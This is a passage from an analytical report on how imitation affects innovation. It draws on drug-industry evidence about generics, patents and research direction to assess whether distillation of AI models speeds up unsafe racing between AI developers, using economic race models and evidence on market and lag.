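Copying may also affect safety by changing how the original developers behave. If rivals can cheaply imitate a new product, its maker might hurry to release the next one, cut back its research, or switch to products that are harder to copy. Economists have studied these responses in the drug industry for more than 40 years, and their evidence is strongest for switching.

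### What it cost to copy a new product

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, were the first to systematically measure the cost of imitating products. They collected figures on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the original makers estimated the cost of imitating the other 14. The costs covered every stage from applied research to building a factory and starting sales, including any work needed to get around a patent legally.

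On average, an imitation cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long. But for about half the products, the imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. About one in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the original maker had practical knowledge that did not appear in its patents.

Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that rivals imitated 60% of successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by about 30% for drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, adds that companies would not have introduced about half of the patented products without patent protection. Most of those products were drugs. Outside the drug industry, the share was below a quarter. These were the companies' own estimates,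 and patent holders have a reason to stress the value of patents.

Drugs were unusual because they were cheap to copy but expensive to prove safe and effective. A rival's chemists could often work out what a new drug contained and quickly start making it, while its inventor had to pay for the trials. Mansfield's figures predate the 1984 law that excused generic companies from repeating those trials, so the gap between the cost of inventing a drug and the cost of copying it is probably much wider now.

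### How long an original sells without generics

An American patent lasts 20 years from application, but a drug company usually applies before it starts testing the drug in people. The 1984 law restores some of the time lost to trials and review by extending one patent per drug. The extension equals half of the trial period plus all of the FDA's review, up to five years, and the extended patent cannot run more than 14 years past approval.

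Drugs that need long trials still have less patent life left after approval. Suppose a company already has its patent when trials start, two years after it applied, and FDA's review takes one year. If the trials last seven years, ten years of patent remain at approval, and the extension raises this to the 14-year limit. If they last 11 years, only six years remain, and the maximum extension raises this to 11.

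A drug with a new active ingredient also gets five years without generics after approval, whether or not it has a patent. Since 2010, biologics have received 12 years.

Estimates of how long chemical drugs sell without generics range from about 12 to 14 years. Written Description's *Hemphill & Sampat on pharma market life* (2011) gives an average of 12.2 years for drugs that first faced generics between 2001 and 2010. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2021) reports a median of 14.4 years for 264 chemical drugs, and 21.5 years for biologics, based on only four. The increase from 12.2 to 14.4 years may come from the different methods. Durvasula and Ouellette used a single method in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (2026) and found that the average had hardly changed over the decades.

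Once generics arrive, the original quickly loses most of its sales. *Recent trends in brand-name and generic drug competition* reports that brands first facing generics in 2011 or 2012 kept an average of 16% of unit sales after a year. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, cite research showing that when only one generic is on the market, it sells for about 61% of the brand's price, and that the price falls further as more companies enter. The brand's maker often responds by raising its own price, because the remaining customers are loyal to the brand.

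### The race to challenge patents first

A generic company can seek approval before the original drug's patents expire by telling FDA that a patent is invalid or that its own product does not infringe it. It can do this as early as four years after the original's approval. If the patent's owner sues promptly, FDA cannot approve the generic for up to 30 months unless the generic company wins sooner.

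Such a lawsuit can cost each side about $6 million through trial and appeal, and if the challenger gets the patent struck down, every other generic company benefits. Congress therefore rewarded the first challenger with 180 days in which the FDA will not approve other generics, so the challenger competes only with the brand. For a best-selling drug, this can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

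The 180-day reward gave generic companies a strong reason to file early. Of 210 drugs in *Predicting patent challenges for small-molecule drugs*, 57% were challenged within a year of the date the law first allowed it. But the reward cannot explain all early competition. Center for Biosimilars' *New biologics are skewing exclusivity periods longer, study says* reports that for almost half of new drugs, the first generics did not qualify for the reward.

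Brand-name companies responded to generic competition by obtaining more patents. Durvasula and Ouellette found that the typical new drug had one patent in 1990 and seven in 2014. The asthma drug Singulair, approved in 1998, had a single patent, and the FDA approved a generic on the day it expired, 14 years later. Esbriet, a lung drug approved in 2014, eventually had 20 patents that could have kept generics out for nearly 19 years, but challengers brought a generic to market after eight. Durvasula and Ouellette call this an arms race, and their figures suggest that the patent lawsuits cost two to four billion dollars a year. The companies are competing over when copying may begin, which does not require anyone to invent a new drug sooner.

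### Where companies moved their research

Generic competition could change the total amount of drug research, its direction (which diseases and types of drug companies work on) or its speed. The most detailed study concerns direction. Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a working paper they revised in 2022, used American data from 1998 to 2010. They divided medicines into 126 markets, such as beta blockers, and counted the new compounds that each company brought into laboratory testing or first human trials each year. They then compared this count with the generic competition the company had faced in that market the year before:

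generic competition = *G* / (*G* + *B*)

*G* is the quantity of generics sold in the market, and *B* is the quantity of the company's own brands sold there. If 60 million doses of generics and 40 million doses of the company's brands are sold, the result is 60%.

In the main estimate, a 10% rise in this measure, for example from 60% to 66%, was associated with a 6.7% fall in the number of new compounds the company developed for that market. When Branstetter and colleagues looked at whole markets instead of individual companies, the fall was only 1.1%, and the evidence for it was weak. Other companies may have taken up much of the work that one company dropped.

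Failing research could also raise the measure of generic competition, because a company with few new drugs to replace its old ones loses sales to generics. To reduce this problem, Branstetter and colleagues isolated the changes in generic competition that came from patent challenges and court rulings, which they argue had little to do with the success of a company's research. The estimated fall grew to between 12.5% and 13.9%, but shrank to between 3.0% and 3.6% when they also accounted for each company's research in the previous year. The evidence that companies moved away from markets with many generics is therefore good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

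Other checks support the conclusion that generics were at least part of the cause. Generic competition had no clear effect on drugs already in later trials, which companies are reluctant to abandon after spending so much on them. It also had no clear effect on research into drugs for epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors often avoid switching a patient whose treatment is working. The companies with the best record of new drugs in a market hardly cut back there.

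As generic competition grew in a market, companies also began work on fewer chemical drugs there and more biologics. Biologics were harder to copy because United States law had no abbreviated approval route for copies of them during the study period.

### Whether total research fell

Drug development activity decreased in the markets affected by generics, but the total number of compounds in early development rose during the study period. ITIF's *Can Competition Hurt Innovation?* (2015), a think tank's summary of an early version of the paper, says that drug development activity decreases after generics arrive, which a reader could easily take to mean that the industry as a whole did less research.

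Although the total rose, it might have risen faster without generics, so their effect on it remains unsettled. Branstetter and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Cook and others that found signs of a fall in research spending, but it used figures for the whole economy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of generics from other changes. They also cite a projection by Goldman and colleagues (2011) that giving chemical drugs 12 years of protection instead of five would produce 228 more drugs over 40 years, or fewer than six a year. Branstetter and colleagues say a 2019 study by Stephen Murphy confirms some of their findings about the direction of research.

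It is also unclear whether the change in direction helped patients, and Branstetter and colleagues do not take a side. A new drug may be worth more where few treatments exist than where doctors can already choose among several cheap ones. But companies may have given up on chemical drugs that would have worked as well as existing ones and caused fewer side effects.

### New versions of old drugs, and payments to delay generics

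Critics say brand-name companies respond to generics by making minor changes to old drugs, such as replacing a capsule with a tablet, to get more time without competition. Durvasula and Ouellette found some support for this in chemical drugs approved between 1985 and 2014. Drugs with more patents had more approvals for new dosage forms, but no clear increase in approvals for new diseases or groups of patients. Each extra patent was also associated with about 4% more clinical trials after approval, so some of the patents may reflect real research. These are correlations, and a new dosage form can help patients who struggle to swallow the old one.

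When Branstetter and colleagues counted only compounds that were the first of their kind, a 10% rise in generic competition still went with a 6.0% fall, so a drop in minor changes to existing drugs does not account for the fall in research they found.

Researchers at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School studied more than 100 of the best-selling drugs of 2012 and found that patents added after launch did little to delay generics, which arrived after 13.35 years on average. This agrees with Durvasula and Ouellette's finding that the average has stayed flat. But neither result rules out a problem with reformulations. A generic version of a drug's old capsule might arrive on time and still save little money if doctors had already moved most patients to a patented tablet.

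A brand-name company can also pay a challenger to drop its lawsuit and stay off the market for a while. Hemphill and Sampat show why both sides might agree, using the example of a drug that earns $1 billion a year. If generics took 80% of its sales at a 40% discount, they would earn $480 million and the brand would keep $200 million, for a total of $680 million. If the generics wait a year, the brand earns the full $1 billion, so the two companies have $320 million more to divide, all of it from patients and insurers. If the challenger is also the company entitled to the 180-day reward, its delay can hold up other generics. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate competition law.

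Most of the public defence of patent settlements comes from the industry. MedPath's *Patent settlements accelerate generic and biosimilar market entry* describes a report, promoted by the generic makers' trade group, that credits 84 settlements with bringing products to market a combined 5,365 months early, an average of more than five years each. In its main example, the report measures how early the product arrived against the date the patent would have expired. But a court might have struck the patent down long before that date, so the settlement could have delayed the generic. The figures also don't measure the effect on research. A longer monopoly gives a company more money to spend on new drugs but less need to replace the old one.

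### Whether companies worked faster

There is very little evidence on how generic competition affected the speed of drug development. Branstetter and colleagues counted how many compounds entered testing, not how long each took to reach patients. The closest figure comes from *America's intellectual property system* (2025), in which the drug company Johnson & Johnson argues for strong patents. It reports that the first drugs in new classes face a brand-name rival in the same class after 2.5 years on average, and a quarter face one within a year. Since a new drug takes much longer than that to develop, most of those rivals must have been in development before the first drug was approved. The figure therefore reflects competition between inventors and does not show how companies responded to generics.

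Patent law does give companies a reason to hurry, because slow trials use up the time they have to sell without generics. In the earlier example, a drug with 11 years of trials got three years less protection than one with seven. Companies can also respond by choosing drugs that need shorter trials. Durvasula and Ouellette cite a 2015 study by Budish, Roin and Williams, which found that companies invest too little in cancer drugs that need long trials.

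Companies could avoid long trials by developing a different drug, but throughout the period these studies cover, they had to test a new drug's safety before selling it. The drug record therefore cannot show whether easy imitation makes companies spend less on safety when the law lets them choose, as it mostly does for AI developers.

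## Judging whether distillation speeds up racing between AI developers

AI developers are racing if fear of a rival makes them test their models less or release them sooner. Distillation makes a lead less valuable, which could discourage racing, but it also brings more companies close behind the leader, which could encourage it.

### How a shorter lead affects the leader

Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a model that earns $0.5 billion a month until a rival matches it, and nothing afterwards (the numbers are invented). The company needs a ten-month lead to break even. If the lead lasts 18 months, the model earns $9 billion, a profit of $4 billion. If a distilled copy arrives after six months, the model earns only $3 billion and the company loses $2 billion.

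A company that expects its model to be copied might stop building such models, or slow down and wait until cheaper chips bring the cost below $3 billion. Either response would reduce racing between developers.

But the company might hurry instead. Suppose it is finishing a successor that would also earn $0.5 billion a month, and a rival's own research will match that successor on a fixed date. Releasing the successor a month sooner replaces a month of the old model's earnings with a month of the successor's. If nobody has matched the old model, the company gains nothing by this. If a copy has already cut the old model's earnings to $0.2 billion a month, it gains $0.3 billion. The company could save that month by cutting its safety tests short.

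The incentive to release early is much weaker if the only threat to the successor is another distilled copy. A distiller can't collect the successor's answers until it has access to the model, so the copy arrives about six months after release, whatever the release date. Releasing a month early therefore only brings in the same $3 billion a month sooner, which is worth $25 million in interest at 10% a year. Whether copying makes the leader hurry therefore depends on how many customers leave when a copy appears, and on whether other rivals are close behind.

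### New rivals, safety costs and private models

Distillation can create those rivals. A company that could not have afforded to develop a leading model from scratch can come within a few months of the leader by copying, then use its own research to compete for first place.

A copy can also put pressure on the original's provider to spend less on safety. If running a model costs $2 per million tokens, and monitoring and filters add $0.50, a host that leaves them out can profit at $2.20, a price at which the original's provider would lose money. Customers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper service, as Ball argues they do with generic drugs. But some customers do pay for assurance. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold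 liable, and a downloaded file of weights provides neither.

A leading developer could avoid distillation by keeping its best model private and using it for its own research. It would give up sales of that model. Rivals would also know less about how far ahead it was, and that uncertainty could make them more cautious or more anxious.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Distillation might reduce the temptation to develop unsafely for a company that is behind, by giving it a cheaper way to catch up, and increase it for a leader that fears losing its place. But companies may behave differently from participants in a simplified game.

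### Models of a race with a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins and avoids disaster, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

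If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 60%. If distillation cut the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety would fall to 20%. Of all the models discussed here, this one makes the simplest case that copying is dangerous.

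More teams usually make the race more dangerous too. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, *e* is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader that can see a close rival takes more risks.

The race ends when the first team finishes, so a copy of the winning AI would come too late to affect the result. Distillation affects the result only if copying earlier models brings a rival closer to finishing before the race ends.

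In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, dividing the same total budget among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises existential risk. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

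Distillation could increase the number of firms in this model. It also lets each firm achieve more with the same money, as a larger budget would. Larger budgets always speed up development in the model, but they can reduce the risk in some markets, especially those with few firms, because each firm can then afford more safety work as well. Copying could therefore raise or lower the overall risk.

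### When firms can slow down and watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

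In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant rate, λ, whenever the leading firm is beyond the safe level. Suppose both firms start level with safety knowledge. They cannot sustain permanent restraint if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above (1 − *g*)α, a firm does better by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so the two firms will not both keep racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

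If copying reduced what a firm gained from its own progress, α would fall. With α at 1.5, the limits would drop to 0.25 and 0.75, so the firms could sustain restraint at lower levels of risk. This supports the view that copying slows the race, but the model doesn't include distillation. Both firms in the model have the same top speed, so a follower can catch up only if the leader slows down, whereas a distiller can catch up while the leader is still racing.

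Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models privately before releasing them. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can respond. A leader that hid its models from distillers could therefore make other developers less willing to slow down.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a broken agreement by racing, and that threat helps keep both firms slow. Leading AI developers are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they release AI models repeatedly and can change their plans.

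### Why distillation is different from sharing everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between AI labs. It covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

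| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario. Gan set the strength of the competition so that three racing labs would spend half their computing on research, as the scenario assumes. Gan then calculated what the labs would do under a common rule. The table therefore illustrates how much competition could matter and is not a forecast. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

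A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π / (Π + *NB*)

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The prize is Π, *B* is what each lab has at stake apart from the prize, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. Gan uses *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and a prize of 3*B*, which gives about 8.3% for three labs. Under a common rule, the figure is just *r*, or 0.25%.

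This formula allows a direct comparison of two of the channels. If copying reduced the prize from 3*B* to *B*, the figure for three labs would fall to 4.5%. Gan calculates that they would then spend only about 8% of their computing on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. But if copying also brought more labs into the race, the figure would rise again, getting back to 8.3% with nine labs. This uses Gan's main assumption that adding labs does not in itself make the industry more dangerous. If each new lab adds its own hazard, research might not increase with the number of labs, though total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

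In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. Distillation shares much less. The copy arrives months after the original model, so the leader still benefits from being first. The original model's answers can pass on skills, but not the training methods, failed experiments or unreleased research behind them. The leader also learns nothing from the copier unless the copier publishes its own work.

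Sharing this little could even intensify the competition by making each extra month of lead more valuable. With two labs, Gan's formula gives the leader a 71% chance of winning the prize if its lead is 12 months, and one more month of lead adds about 1.5 percentage points. If copying cut the lead to four months, the leader's chance would be 57%, and one more month would add about 1.8 points. The follower's gain from an extra month would rise by a similar amount. But Gan fixes safety spending at 5% of computing in the main calculation, so we can't use the model to tell whether labs would cut it in response to copying.

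*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models distillation itself, but leaves out safety and development speed. In the paper, a competitor buys answers from an established company's AI model and uses them to train its own, which may be slightly or much worse. Each user then picks the AI model with the best combination of quality and price. When the original is cheap, a small rise in its price leads the competitor to distil more, because a better copy becomes worth the cost. Above a certain price, the competitor distils less and competes by charging less.

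In one example, the copy is half as good as the original and costs a quarter as much. When the copy arrives, the established company goes from serving 40% of users to serving 10%, and the copy serves 60%. If the company releases its own small distilled model at the same quality and price as the copy, and users prefer the established company when the offers are equal, it takes over that 60%. After launch costs, it recovers a little under half of its lost revenue.

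A large enough fine would also stop the competitor, if someone can detect the distillation, but it would leave users paying monopoly prices. Self-distillation preserves more competition. It also gives the leader a way to respond without rushing out a more powerful model, although the small model would need its own safety tests. Sen and colleagues hold the original model's quality fixed, so their results can't show whether a real company would respond by improving that model faster.

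### How long leaders stay ahead

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how long a lead lasts. Recent estimates range from about four to eight months:

| Models compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the best closed ones, 2026 | Epoch AI, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI, overall ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
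| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI, hacking | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | CAISI, overall ability | 8 months |

It is hard to tell whether leads are getting shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer lag than the three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. But according to The Decoder, AISI's estimate of open models' lag in hacking skills fell from six to ten months in early 2025 to four to seven months.

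Converting a gap in scores into months also requires choosing a method. Open models have trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, while the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, yet Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. Both figures can be right because the leading score rises in jumps as new models arrive. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 explains that comparing a model with the next one above or below it will overestimate or underestimate the lag, and prefers to fit a smooth trend to each group.

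The gap can almost disappear on other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A small percentage can still represent months of work, and models can score similarly on easy tests even when their abilities differ more widely. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics test and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

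In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes Moonshot's own statement that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks. If so, K3's lag is longer than its scores suggest.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of copying. They compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones, and either group may include models that were developed with little or no distillation.

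### How customers, investors and developers reacted

The company in the invented example lost all its customers when a copy arrived, but real customers have moved more slowly. Taboga cites a mid-2025 study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, which found that closed models handled about 80% of the text even though they cost about six times as much as open models, which performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had 23% of the traffic, but their usage was almost 40 times its January 2025 level because the market had grown so quickly. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its figures may exaggerate how readily other customers change models.

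Investors reacted strongly to two Chinese models that appeared to have almost caught up. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $15, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compares the change in share prices over a few days around each release:

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
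|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Z.ai | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| OpenAI | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | – | −1.8% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from thinly traded contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, because neither company's shares were listed. Taboga interprets the fall after R1 as a response to its low reported cost, which suggested that developers would need fewer chips. K3 was not especially cheap, but it gave customers another strong supplier, and other Chinese developers selling similar models were the most exposed. Both periods included company earnings reports, and the second also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so these falls do not measure the effect of either model.

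If investors had thought that K3 made a lead nearly worthless, the leaders would probably have lost the most, but they seem to have lost much less than Z.ai and MiniMax. R1 clearly did not persuade the industry to stop investing, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. We cannot tell from share prices and chip sales whether anyone cut safety tests.

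Release dates don't clearly show whether distillation speeds up racing. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 came 96 days after o1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record 104 days after o1, even though DeepSeek released R1 in between. OpenAI's o3 followed only 16 days later. The trend in the leading score is more informative than these few intervals. The score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, with no obvious acceleration as distillation spread, though progress might have slowed without competition from copies.

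Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which immediately ranked first in Artificial Analysis's main ranking, and Google released new models. Training a leading model takes much longer than that, so K3 can at most have changed when these models were released. Taboga notes speculation that American developers hold back finished models to release when a competitor does, but found no public evidence of it. An early release would be a safety problem only if the company had planned to use the extra time for testing.

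Competition may also shift from building models to supplying them. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers soon after the release because it lacked computing capacity. In The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026), Fedasiuk, a professor, predicts that if Chinese models keep improving, the race will be about deploying leading abilities rather than developing them. A company in such a race could save money by cutting filters and monitoring, even if its research did not speed up.

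Leading developers say they feel pressure from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. They say the obstacle is that each company may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, so the leader's closest rivals are usually other American developers. Their race would continue even if Chinese companies stopped distilling models.

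### Is distillation the main reason the gap narrowed?

The US official who told Reuters that distillation was the main cause may have had evidence that is not public. The strongest public clue concerns Kimi K3, which the White House accuses Moonshot of copying from Anthropic (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Taboga points out that K3's best reported results were in reasoning, coding and using tools, the same skills Anthropic says Moonshot extracted from Claude. But these are also the skills customers want most, so Moonshot would probably have worked on them anyway.

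Several other causes could have narrowed the gap. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that leading Chinese developers have mostly published details of their models, which helps them learn from one another. Another possible cause is more efficient engineering. DeepSeek designed R1 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the base model, while Stanford estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. Analysts have questioned DeepSeek's figure, and it leaves out earlier research and experiments, but the design could have saved money whether or not DeepSeek trained on answers from American models.

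Computing power mainly helps explain why the gap has not closed. USCC says America's computing advantage has kept its best models a step ahead, even though the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. Distillation can reduce a developer's need for chips, but Reuters says it can't remove that need or reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

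There is also a technical reason to expect copies to lag on long tasks. A student that imitates its teacher has little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

If a copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after 100. Taboga uses this to explain why imitation may bring a copy close to the original on short tests but not on long projects. GLM-5.2's results fit that pattern, since it nearly matched the leaders in mathematics but did far worse on PortBench. But less computing or more tuning to public tests could produce the same pattern. K3's weak hacking results are even less conclusive, because CAISI estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark.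 A developer can also reduce the build-up of mistakes with reinforcement learning, which lets the copy practise on its own attempts.

Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers catch up, but the public evidence does not show that it helped more than their engineering and published research did. Even if it did, that would explain only how rivals got closer. The leaders might have responded by slowing down.

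### How to test for cause and effect

A developer could measure distillation's effect on ability by training two student models from the same starting model with the same total budget. One would learn from a leading model's answers, and the other from material that people or the student itself had produced. If the first scored 4 points higher on Epoch AI's index, distillation would have saved a little over three months at the current rate of progress. The test should include long tasks and several runs of each kind.

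Measuring the effect on racing is harder, since nobody can assign companies at random to be copied. Researchers could instead find a change that makes some models harder to distil but leaves others exposed, such as Anthropic's restriction on editing Claude's conversation history, and compare how long each company tests its models before and after it. If average testing time stayed at 40 days for companies with protected models but fell from 40 to 30 days for the others, researchers would estimate that exposure to copying shortened testing by ten days. Branstetter and colleagues used patent challenges in a similar way to separate the effect of generics from other influences on drug research.

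The result would still be uncertain because there are only a few leading developers, and a company might adopt stronger protection because it was already losing customers to copies. Protected companies would also react to their unprotected rivals, so neither group would show what happens without copying. A sudden change that a company did not choose, such as a court ruling or a new law against distillation, would be a better test.

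Researchers would also need developers to disclose when they finished training each model, how much time and computing they spent on safety tests, and which planned tests they dropped. Researchers couldn't tell from release dates alone whether a company was releasing models more often because it had automated its safety tests or because it had stopped doing them.
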